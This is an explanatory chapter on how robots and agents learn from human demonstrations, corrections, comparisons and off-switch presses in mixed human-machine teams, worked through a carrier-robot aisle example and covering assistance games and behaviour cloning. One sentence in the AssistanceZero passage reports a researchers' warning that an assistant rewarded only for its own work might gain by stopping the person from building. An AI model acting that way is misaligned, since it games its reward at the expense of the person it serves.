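# Learning from human feedback in mixed groups of people and machines

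## People and machines as teachers and learners in one team

A mixed group is a team of at least one person and at least one machine agent that share a task. An agent here is anything that observes its situation and chooses what to do next, including people, robots and programs. Team members constantly teach one another. For example, a packer shows a robot where the boxes go, or a nurse overrules a scheduling program. The teacher is the person or machine that gives guidance, and the learner is the person or machine whose behaviour changes because of it.

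Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, call these teams "mixed-agent groups". They explain that AI research traditionally modelled a single agent that repeatedly acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. It treated everyone else, including people, as part of the environment. That works badly for a team. When a robot hesitates in front of a shelf, the shelf stays put, but a colleague draws conclusions and may step in, so the robot needs some representation of what the colleague believes and intends.

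Gal and Grosz also distinguish teamwork from mere coordination. A self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians and other drivers, but they are not a team because they share no destination. This distinction affects what a machine can learn from people's signals, since a packer's shout is evidence about a goal that the robot shares, while a driver's horn is mostly evidence about where that driver wants to go.

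The subject has roots in the 1990s, when researchers such as Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus worked out what partners must believe and communicate to act on a joint plan. According to Gal and Grosz, one lesson of that period was that designers must build an agent for collaboration from the start, because adding the ability later does not work. Research on teaching robots developed alongside this work. In 2010, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone combined a person's positive and negative signals with an agent's own trial and error. A year later, Matthew Taylor and colleagues found that short human demonstrations helped simulated soccer robots learn faster.

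*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places teaching within a wider programme on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. In a teaching problem, one agent has something to impart, perhaps private information, a skill or a better way of communicating, and the two must "cooperate through a teacher-student relationship". Being a good student is itself a skill. Training a good teacher is difficult because nobody can judge the teaching until the student has learned. The paper also distinguishes "vertical" coordination problems, in which a machine serves a person whose wishes take priority, from "horizontal" ones among several parties whose wishes all count. A mixed group usually has both kinds of problem, whereas one person training one machine has only the vertical kind.

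### The carrier robot

A carrier robot works in an aisle of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the packing bench in cell 4. At each step the robot moves forward one cell, moves back one cell or waits. It earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode (one complete run of the task), and 0 for everything else. A person packs at the bench, and a second robot fetches empty boxes across the same aisle.

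Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent improves by trial and error. OpenAI's introductory lesson *Part 1* defines a state $s$ as a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation as the agent's view of that state, which may be partial. For the carrier alone, the state is its cell, $s \in \{0, 1, 2, 3, 4\}$. An action $a$ is one of the available choices, $a \in \{\text{forward}, \text{wait}, \text{back}\}$. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

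The task reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number the environment or the designer assigns to what happens at step $t$. A packer's "good!" is not a task reward, even when a program stores it as +1.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the discounted total is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

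With $\gamma = 0.9$, a carrier that starts in cell 0 and always moves forward collects 0, 0, 0 and then 1, so its return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s]$$

For the always-forward carrier, cells 0 to 3 have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Cell 4 has a value of 0 because no reward can follow the end of the episode.

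*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds two further quantities. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a]$ is the expected return if the agent takes one particular action first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference that this one action makes:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

For the carrier, cell 2 has a value of 0.9. If it waits, it is still in cell 2 one step later, so waiting has a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and an advantage of −0.09. Moving back has a value of $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ and an advantage of −0.171. Moving forward has an advantage of 0 because the policy would have done that anyway.

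If a less competent carrier moves forward or waits with equal probability in every cell, cells 2 and 3 are worth only about 0.744 and 0.909, and a step forward from cell 2 has an advantage of about +0.074. The advantage differs from the earlier case only because the policy has changed, since the step and the reward are the same. This will matter when deciding what a person's praise measures.

### What a team changes

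Suppose the second robot stops briefly in cell 3, so the carrier waits in cell 2, and the packer calls out "too slow". If the carrier's software treats the remark as criticism of its last action, the carrier learns to wait less, and next time it may drive into the second robot. But the packer may well have meant the second robot, or the way the two robots share the aisle. Credit assignment means working out which action, or which agent, a reward or remark refers to. When one person trains one machine, the agent is rarely in doubt.

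In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023), the person's feedback conveys both the objectives of the task and how the person wants the team to behave.

Teachers also disagree. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a household robot whose owners may have different opinions about where a book belongs. They distinguish this kind of conflict from variation in one person's repeated answers. This seems right, because averaging reduces that variation, but averaging two owners' preferences may produce a location that neither wants.

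Some disagreements arise because people can see different things. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) list supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders among the roles people take, and note that a person's role helps determine what they can observe. A supervisor whose camera shows only the carrier would see an idle robot in cell 2 but not why it was idle.

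Learning in a team is also difficult because the other members are learning too, so "the learning target moves" (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017). *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the other agents' policies keep changing.

If an untrained second robot blocks cell 3 of the aisle for one step on every run, the carrier loses a step in cell 2, and the value of that cell falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The value of cell 0 falls from 0.729 to about 0.656. Both values recover once the second robot has learned to keep clear, though the carrier is no more skilled than before. A demonstration from the first week, in which a person sensibly waited in cell 2, is then a bad example to learn from. With a second robot in the aisle, the cell number is also no longer a complete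 state, because what happens next depends on where that robot is and what it is about to do.

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on teams of people and machines, describes co-learning as an arrangement in which the human and the machine both benefit by learning from each other.

### What guidance can express, and what it costs

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives an example from arithmetic. A student writes 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the sum incorrect, supply the answer 35, or remark that the student forgot to carry. Marking the sum incorrect rules out only 25. Supplying the answer corrects only this sum. The remark about carrying may help the student get many future sums right, provided the student understands it.

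*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, describes similar choices for a robot that restocks warehouse shelves. Its teacher may show it where an item goes, rate a placement, rank several locations or correct the arm as it moves. The options offered limit what the teacher can express. If the robot asks which of two equally bad grasps is better, the teacher cannot use the answer to explain how to hold the object.

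They measure what an answer is worth by its information gain, which is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty:

$$IG = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_c[H(\omega \mid c)]$$

Here $\omega$ is whatever the learner is trying to find out, $c$ is the teacher's answer and $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose the carrier assigns equal probability to each of cells 1 to 4 being the bench, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. A yes or no to "is it cell 3 or 4?" removes 1 bit, and a demonstration that ends at the bench removes both bits. The calculation assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake, and it leaves out the teacher's effort.

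For the carrier, the main kinds of guidance compare roughly like this:

| Guidance | In the aisle | Cost to the teacher | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a recording of the teacher doing the task | The packer drives the carrier from cell 0 to cell 4 | Time, often physical effort, and enough skill to do the task | A whole way of working, including steps the learner has never tried | The reasons, and what to do in situations the teacher never entered |
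| Coaching: a takeover, correction or hint during practice | The packer pushes a stalled carrier out of cell 2 | Steady attention, with bursts of effort | A better action at the point where the learner went wrong | Whether silence elsewhere meant approval or inattention |
| Evaluative feedback: a signal that behaviour was good or bad | The packer presses a "good" or "bad" button | Little per press, but often many presses | Whether the teacher liked what just happened | What to do instead, and often which action or member the signal concerns |
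| Comparison: a choice between two behaviours | The packer picks the better of two recorded runs | Little per choice, but choices add up | A ranking, even of runs the teacher could not perform | How strong the preference is, and how to beat both runs |
| Advice in words | "Let the other robot cross first" | A sentence or two | Rules, exceptions, reasons, and which member the teacher means | Precise movements, which are hard to describe; the learner may also misread the sentence |

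Demonstrations and corrections mean different things, though they can look alike in a log file because both record a person producing good behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as standing on its own and a correction as improving on a particular stretch of what the learner did. A correction therefore loses much of its meaning if nobody kept a record of the behaviour it corrected.

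The cost column is the least reliable part of the table. Cui and colleagues point out that the field has no common measure of the time and effort that teaching takes. Researchers mostly report minutes or self-rated mental load, and self-ratings vary greatly between people.

The available measurements do not give a simple ranking of feedback methods by effort. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with an earlier group of 12 who guided a robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Without the physical item, the gap narrowed to 20.1 against 22.7. Comparisons were therefore less physically demanding,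 but it is unclear whether they took much less mental effort.

Comparisons took far longer than a questionnaire or free comments in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026). Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and indicated how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The questionnaire took them 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full set had 153 comparisons, and participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that pace, the whole set would have taken almost two hours.

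The two results are compatible. Merker and colleagues asked only ten questions per task, and their software picked each one for how much the answer would reveal. Shankar and colleagues used a baseline that asked about every pair, so their result is stronger evidence against exhaustive comparison than against comparisons in general. Verbal instructions were also easier to use in that kitchen because participants had only three settings to talk about. An instruction like "Slower near my wheelchair" works well for a speed setting but would not teach a robot how to grip a mug.

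Choosing a teaching signal involves more than cost and information. Mirsky and colleagues warn against treating different signals as interchangeable, because a person's feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken inference about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help.

Suppose the carrier sets a box down at the left end of the bench and the packer says "not there". This one box may be in the way, or the carrier may have guessed the wrong goal and the packer wanted the box back in storage. The packer may like the left end clear at all times, or may not want a robot putting anything on the bench at all. Depending on what the packer meant, the right response ranges from moving one box to never putting anything on the bench again. Software that records only −1 against the last action loses the information it needs to choose between these responses.

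Mirsky and colleagues add that an agent must recognise when its representation cannot express what the person is trying to teach. For example, a carrier whose state is only a cell number cannot store the rule "heavy boxes go on the left", however often the packer repeats it.

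## How an agent infers what its teammates want

The carrier can learn something about what a packer wants from the packer's actions, even if the packer says nothing. If the packer walks towards the bench with a roll of tape, the next box probably belongs at the bench. To draw that conclusion, the carrier has to assume something about how people act when they have a goal, and many of its mistakes will come from getting that assumption wrong.

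### A shared reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants and which only the person can see. At each step both players observe the state $s_t$, choose their actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and receive

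$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The robot starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible $\theta$, and revises it as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else.

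In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward, so a robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning tries to help that person get coffee. If the robot instead copied the person's reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. Inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward from recorded behaviour, traditionally assumed an expert who does the task efficiently, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example to show why this is poor teaching. In it, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

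Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are slightly better. An expert working alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot expects expert behaviour, so it learns from this only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the first step is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, the total is $92(1-\theta)$ if the person makes two staples and 51 if they make one of each, so a person who mildly prefers staples should still make one of each whenever $\theta$ is above 41/92, or about 0.446.

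They then ran a simulation on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. In their illustration, the grid had two good areas. The simulated expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. A simulated teacher visited both. Across the 500 settings, robots that learned from the teacher estimated the reward more accurately, and then collected more of it, than robots that learned from the expert.

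### From a choice to a belief

Real people take wrong turns, so most methods assume only that a person is more likely to pick a better option. The usual formula makes the probability of an option $c$ proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, V(c;\theta))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, V(c';\theta))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $V(c;\theta)$ is the value of option $c$ if the goal is $\theta$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the best option. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational". After seeing a choice, the robot updates its belief about the goal with Bayes' rule, $P(\theta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$.

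Suppose the aisle has a loading dock in cell 0 as well as the bench in cell 4, and the carrier thinks the packer is equally likely to be heading for either. The packer stands in cell 2. With a discount of 0.9 and $\beta = 10$, the formula gives:

| Packer's move from cell 2 | Value if the goal is the bench | Probability | Value if the goal is the dock | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.729 | 0.11 |
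| Wait | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Left | 0.729 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The packer steps right, so the carrier's belief that the goal is the bench rises from 0.5 to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.11), or about 0.85. If the packer had waited, the belief would have stayed at 0.5, because waiting is equally likely under both goals.

The answer depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the same step raises the belief only to 0.54. Even if the packer walks all the way to the bench, the two steps raise it only to 0.58, far too late to be useful. With $\beta = 50$, one step raises it to 0.9998. This is dangerous if the packer's true $\beta$ is 10, because such a packer steps left about one time in nine on the way to the bench. A carrier that assumes 50 would treat that step as near-proof and set off for the dock.

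Overestimating $\beta$ also makes teaching harder. In the grid simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was right.

The formula multiplies $\beta$ by value, so if the designer raises the reward for reaching the bench from 1 to 10, a $\beta$ of 1 describes the same behavior that a $\beta$ of 10 did before. A $\beta$ taken from another project is therefore meaningful only if the rewards in both projects have the same scale.

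### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

The step to the right was a choice among three moves. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that many other kinds of behaviour fit the same formula once the designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, which is often implicit, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a robot can evaluate a path but cannot directly evaluate a button press.

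| Signal | Options the person had | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The chosen path with all the others |
| Correction of a moving arm | Every push the person could have given | The path that results from this push with the paths from other pushes |
| Switching the robot off | Press the switch or leave it alone | Stopping here with carrying on as planned |
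| An untrodden carpet | Every state in which people could have left the room | The past behaviour that would explain this state with the behaviour that would explain others |

The off switch is the least obvious of these. Suppose the carrier is driving right from cell 2 and the packer switches it off. If the goal were the bench, carrying on would be worth 0.9 and stopping would be worth 0, so with $\beta = 10$ the packer would press the switch about once in 8,000 times. If the goal were the dock, both actions would be worth 0, and the packer would press it half the time. The carrier becomes almost certain (0.9998) that the goal is the dock. This reasoning is correct if there are only two possible goals and no other reason to stop a robot, but it fails if the packer pressed the switch because a colleague was kneeling in cell 3.

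Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the set of options is implicit, the robot never observes it and may infer it incorrectly. In a team, other members keep changing the set. If the second robot is blocking cell 3, the packer can only wait or step left. A step left then supports the dock at 0.70, compared with 0.85 when the aisle is clear. A carrier that does not track the second robot will treat a step taken to avoid that robot as stronger evidence for the dock than it is.

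*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the more general point that the robot's update depends on the person's entire policy, including what the person would have done under other goals. The same step can therefore give the robot different evidence about the goals of two people whose policies differ.

A common formula lets the robot combine signals. It can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, a later correction and a press of the off switch, provided each depends on the goal and not on the other signals. This is a strong assumption, since a packer who has corrected the carrier twice without effect may press the switch out of irritation.

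The formula also lets a robot request whichever signal would provide the most information. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Showing and doing

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half's bonus depended on how well a partner, who would see their moves but did not know the goal, later did on the task.

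For two of the goals, one route clearly indicated the intended goal, while another was equally short but ambiguous. People who were showing the task took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In the second experiment, participants crossed coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which lost them 2 points. The showing group again performed for a learner. They moved back and forth across several safe colours, and on average returned to an already visited cell 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Although the algorithm expects efficient behaviour, it learned the rewards better from the showing group than from the doing group.

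Building a robot that expects to be taught seems a natural next step. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared two ways a robot can interpret a person's actions. A literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is choosing actions in order to inform a literal robot.

In one example, a robot does not know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. A literal person, who is not trying to teach, would take the pavement half the time if grass were allowed. A literal robot assumes it is watching such a person, so if it started at 50%, it now puts the chance that grass is forbidden at about 67%. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it was. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching, so it concludes that grass is forbidden. If the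 person was not teaching, the robot is far too confident.

Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is always at least as bad as the opposite one. Write $U(\text{person}, \text{robot})$ for the reward the pair earns together:

$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \ge U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{ped})$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

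In the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot guessed the rewards slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot even from people who were trying to teach, the case in which the proof puts the pedagogic robot ahead. The difference was small enough to be chance. Part of the reason for the result is that only 70.0% of those people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified.

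A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help an agent infer what they want. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which one model is better than another at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want.

I would not rely too heavily on one set of recordings from a coloured grid, made with participants who believed they were teaching a person.

Even so, it is safer to start with the literal reading. The agent loses little by it if the packer is teaching, and it does less harm than assuming the packer is teaching when they are just trying to get to the bench.

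### When the real goal is missing

Both kinds of robot choose among the goals they know about. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of those goals add up to 1, so some goal always looks most likely, even if the person wants something else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for the robot to detect when this happens. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the goal, rather than treating $\beta$ as fixed. If a known goal explains the person's behaviour, that goal gets a high $\beta$. If the behaviour looks erratic under every known goal, they all get a low $\beta$, and the robot should suspect that its list is missing what the person wants.

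Suppose the packer is clearing up spilled tape and steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and back, twice. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of those four steps is 0.0039 if the goal is the bench and 0.0047 if it is the dock. If the packer moved at random, the probability would be 0.0123. A carrier with a fixed $\beta$ would slightly favour the dock, but one that also estimates $\beta$ would find that random movement explains the steps better than either goal, and that it does not understand what the packer is doing.

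Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, confidence was low for every goal.

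The method failed when the two aims overlapped. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong aim. A low $\beta$ can also just mean that the teacher is clumsy. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's mathematically ideal path lowered it to table height immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, but all 12 together were enough for the robot to infer the right goal.

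In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot arm while it moved. Estimating $\beta$ led to significantly better behaviour than holding it constant when the correction concerned something the robot could not represent, but there was no significant difference when the robot could represent it. Estimating $\beta$ helps by keeping the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but the robot still does not learn the missing preference.

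### When to ask

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when the most likely $\beta$ falls below a threshold for every goal. A robot may also need to ask when it understands the goals but cannot tell which one applies.

Suppose the carrier is in cell 2 and must bring a box to wherever the packer is going. It thinks the packer is going to the bench with probability 0.85. If it heads there and is right, it earns 0.9. If it is wrong, it finds out on arrival, drives back to the dock and earns $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Guessing therefore earns about 0.85 on average. Asking "bench or dock?" takes one step and guarantees 0.81 if the packer answers correctly, so the carrier should guess. With these numbers, asking is better only when the carrier's probability for the more likely goal is below about 0.71.

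If a box delivered to the wrong place is lost for good, the guess is worth only 0.76 and the carrier should ask. The confidence threshold for acting rises to 0.9. The same belief can justify acting in one task and asking in another, so a single threshold will be wrong for some tasks.

This calculation leaves out the packer's time. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent has to weigh the value of an answer against the disruption of asking, and that repeated requests for approval become a burden. Watching for another step is sometimes a good compromise, but it delays help. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem in a block-building task, where a helper that guesses late has little left to help with and one that guesses too early can end up working on the wrong goal.

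When neither the bench nor the dock as a goal explains what the packer is doing, it is useless for the carrier to ask "Bench or dock?" The carrier then needs to ask an open question, such as "What are you working on?"

### Can anyone solve a realistic assistance game?

Critics usually object that assistance games are too hard to solve. The robot has to plan while uncertain about the goal, which is computationally intractable in general, and it needs a model of how the person will respond. Until recently, most examples had about ten possible goals or fewer.

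In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the building game Minecraft, from a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 for each incorrect placement or removal.

An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, built 0% of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues raised this to 7% with several adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this last change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

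AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the blueprint of the house the person is building and the person's next action, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated person they trained with. One simulated person approximated a Boltzmann-rational builder, which chooses actions using the exponential formula. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real participants, and it predicted their actions badly. Assistants trained with it, or with another simulated person that simply pursued reward, performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with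 imitation of recorded human play. The exponential formula may be good enough for interpreting one step in an aisle but still simulate a person poorly over a whole task.

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. But the players could only move, place and break blocks, so the study did not test whether such an assistant would ask good questions.

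Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person sees a possibly new $\theta$ and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

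The objection is partly right, because some assistance games are too hard to solve optimally. But that result describes the worst case, and houses have a regular structure that an assistant can exploit. The more serious limitation for a mixed group is that the guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, changing policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up, and we can't assume a human packer will do that.

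## Recording demonstrations and learning from them

When the packer drives the carrier from cell 0 to cell 4, the carrier's software can store each situation and the action the packer chose. The simplest way to use the recording is to train the carrier to choose the same actions. The main difficulty is that a competent teacher rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

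### The procedure

The trainer first chooses a teacher to demonstrate the task, who needs to be good at doing it through the learner's controls. An experienced packer may still drive a robot badly with a joystick. Mattson (2026) notes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that many people have trouble operating even a single robot efficiently from a distance, so it helps to let teachers practise first and discard the practice runs. Ho and colleagues found in their grid experiments that people choose clearer routes when they know they are teaching, so teachers should also know that a machine will learn from the recordings.

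The interface has to produce actions that the learner can take, and it should show the teacher only what the learner will be able to observe. Suppose the recordings contain 20 decisions in cell 2. The packer drove forward 18 times and waited twice, both times because the second robot was in cell 3. If the carrier's state is only its cell number, it can at best learn to wait in cell 2 one time in ten, whether or not cell 3 is occupied. When the second robot is there, the carrier will drive into it nine times out of ten.

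*VLX-Go* (2026) describes a similar failure in a robot that follows people using a camera. Its teacher was a program with access to everyone's true position. Some of the program's commands depended on information the camera could not supply, so the robot learned to accelerate without visual evidence. Collisions rose sharply, and the developers filtered those commands out. When the teacher is a human packer, the trainer can prevent this by having the packer drive from the carrier's camera view, though that makes the driving harder.

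Each recording should include the learner's observations, the actions, who was in control, what the other team members were doing and whether the run succeeded. If the task has a reward, the software should store that too, because the learner may need it later. Runs should start from many positions.

The first step in filtering is to separate out the failures. If the carrier got stuck and the packer rescued it, only the rescue is a demonstration. For robots that fold towels, *RePO-VLA* (2026) recommends keeping the teacher's recovery but not treating the actions that led to the failure as expert behaviour. Filtering successful runs by quality is more contentious, and the evidence comes later in this section.

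The trainer then sets some recordings aside, trains the learner on the rest and runs two tests. The first measures how often the learner predicts the teacher's action in the recordings set aside. A learner can do very well on this test and still fail the second, in which it does the whole task starting from situations the teacher never visited, such as halfway along the aisle or with the second robot parked in an unusual place.

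### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning treats learning from demonstrations as a prediction problem. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to give high probability to the actions in the recordings $D$, usually by minimising the log loss:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Ordinary prediction methods assume that a prediction does not affect later inputs, which is false for a robot. A carrier that stops a moment too late ends up right in front of the second robot. The packer always stopped in time, so no recording covers this situation, and the carrier's next action is close to a guess. That action may lead to a situation even less like the recordings.

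To see how much this can cost, take a task of $T = 100$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in the situations the teacher visited. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step 1 then costs up to 100, a mistake at step 2 up to 99, and so on. Multiplying each of these by 0.001 and adding them gives about 5. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

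$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy. Here $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the total would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound for cloning.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. When Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a person's steering in a racing game, extra laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations did not show what to do when standing right against one. The learner often ended up in that position and stayed there.

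The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later theoretical results are better for some tasks and worse for others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the log loss, where the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner applies one rule at every step. They proved that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's performance and the teacher's grows only linearly with the length of the task, and that querying the teacher during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Their result requires that the learner be able to represent the teacher's policy, which the carrier cannot do because it cannot detect the second robot.

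Imitation errors are worse when actions are continuous, such as the speed of a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that if both teacher and learner follow smooth rules without randomness, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. In an example they built to be hard, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

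Some common techniques reduce this problem. In the same example, a diffusion policy, which draws each action from a learned distribution, did better than plain cloning, and better still when it executed actions in chunks of four or eight. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. Plain cloning is therefore a reasonable first attempt for a carrier with three actions and a complete state. For a robot arm, the trainer should deliberately vary the demonstrations and consider action chunks from the start.

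### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the learner make its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
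5. Train a new policy on everything collected so far.
6. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

The carrier stops nose to nose with the second robot in the aisle, and the packer labels that situation "back". After the next round of training, the carrier has an example to follow for that situation.

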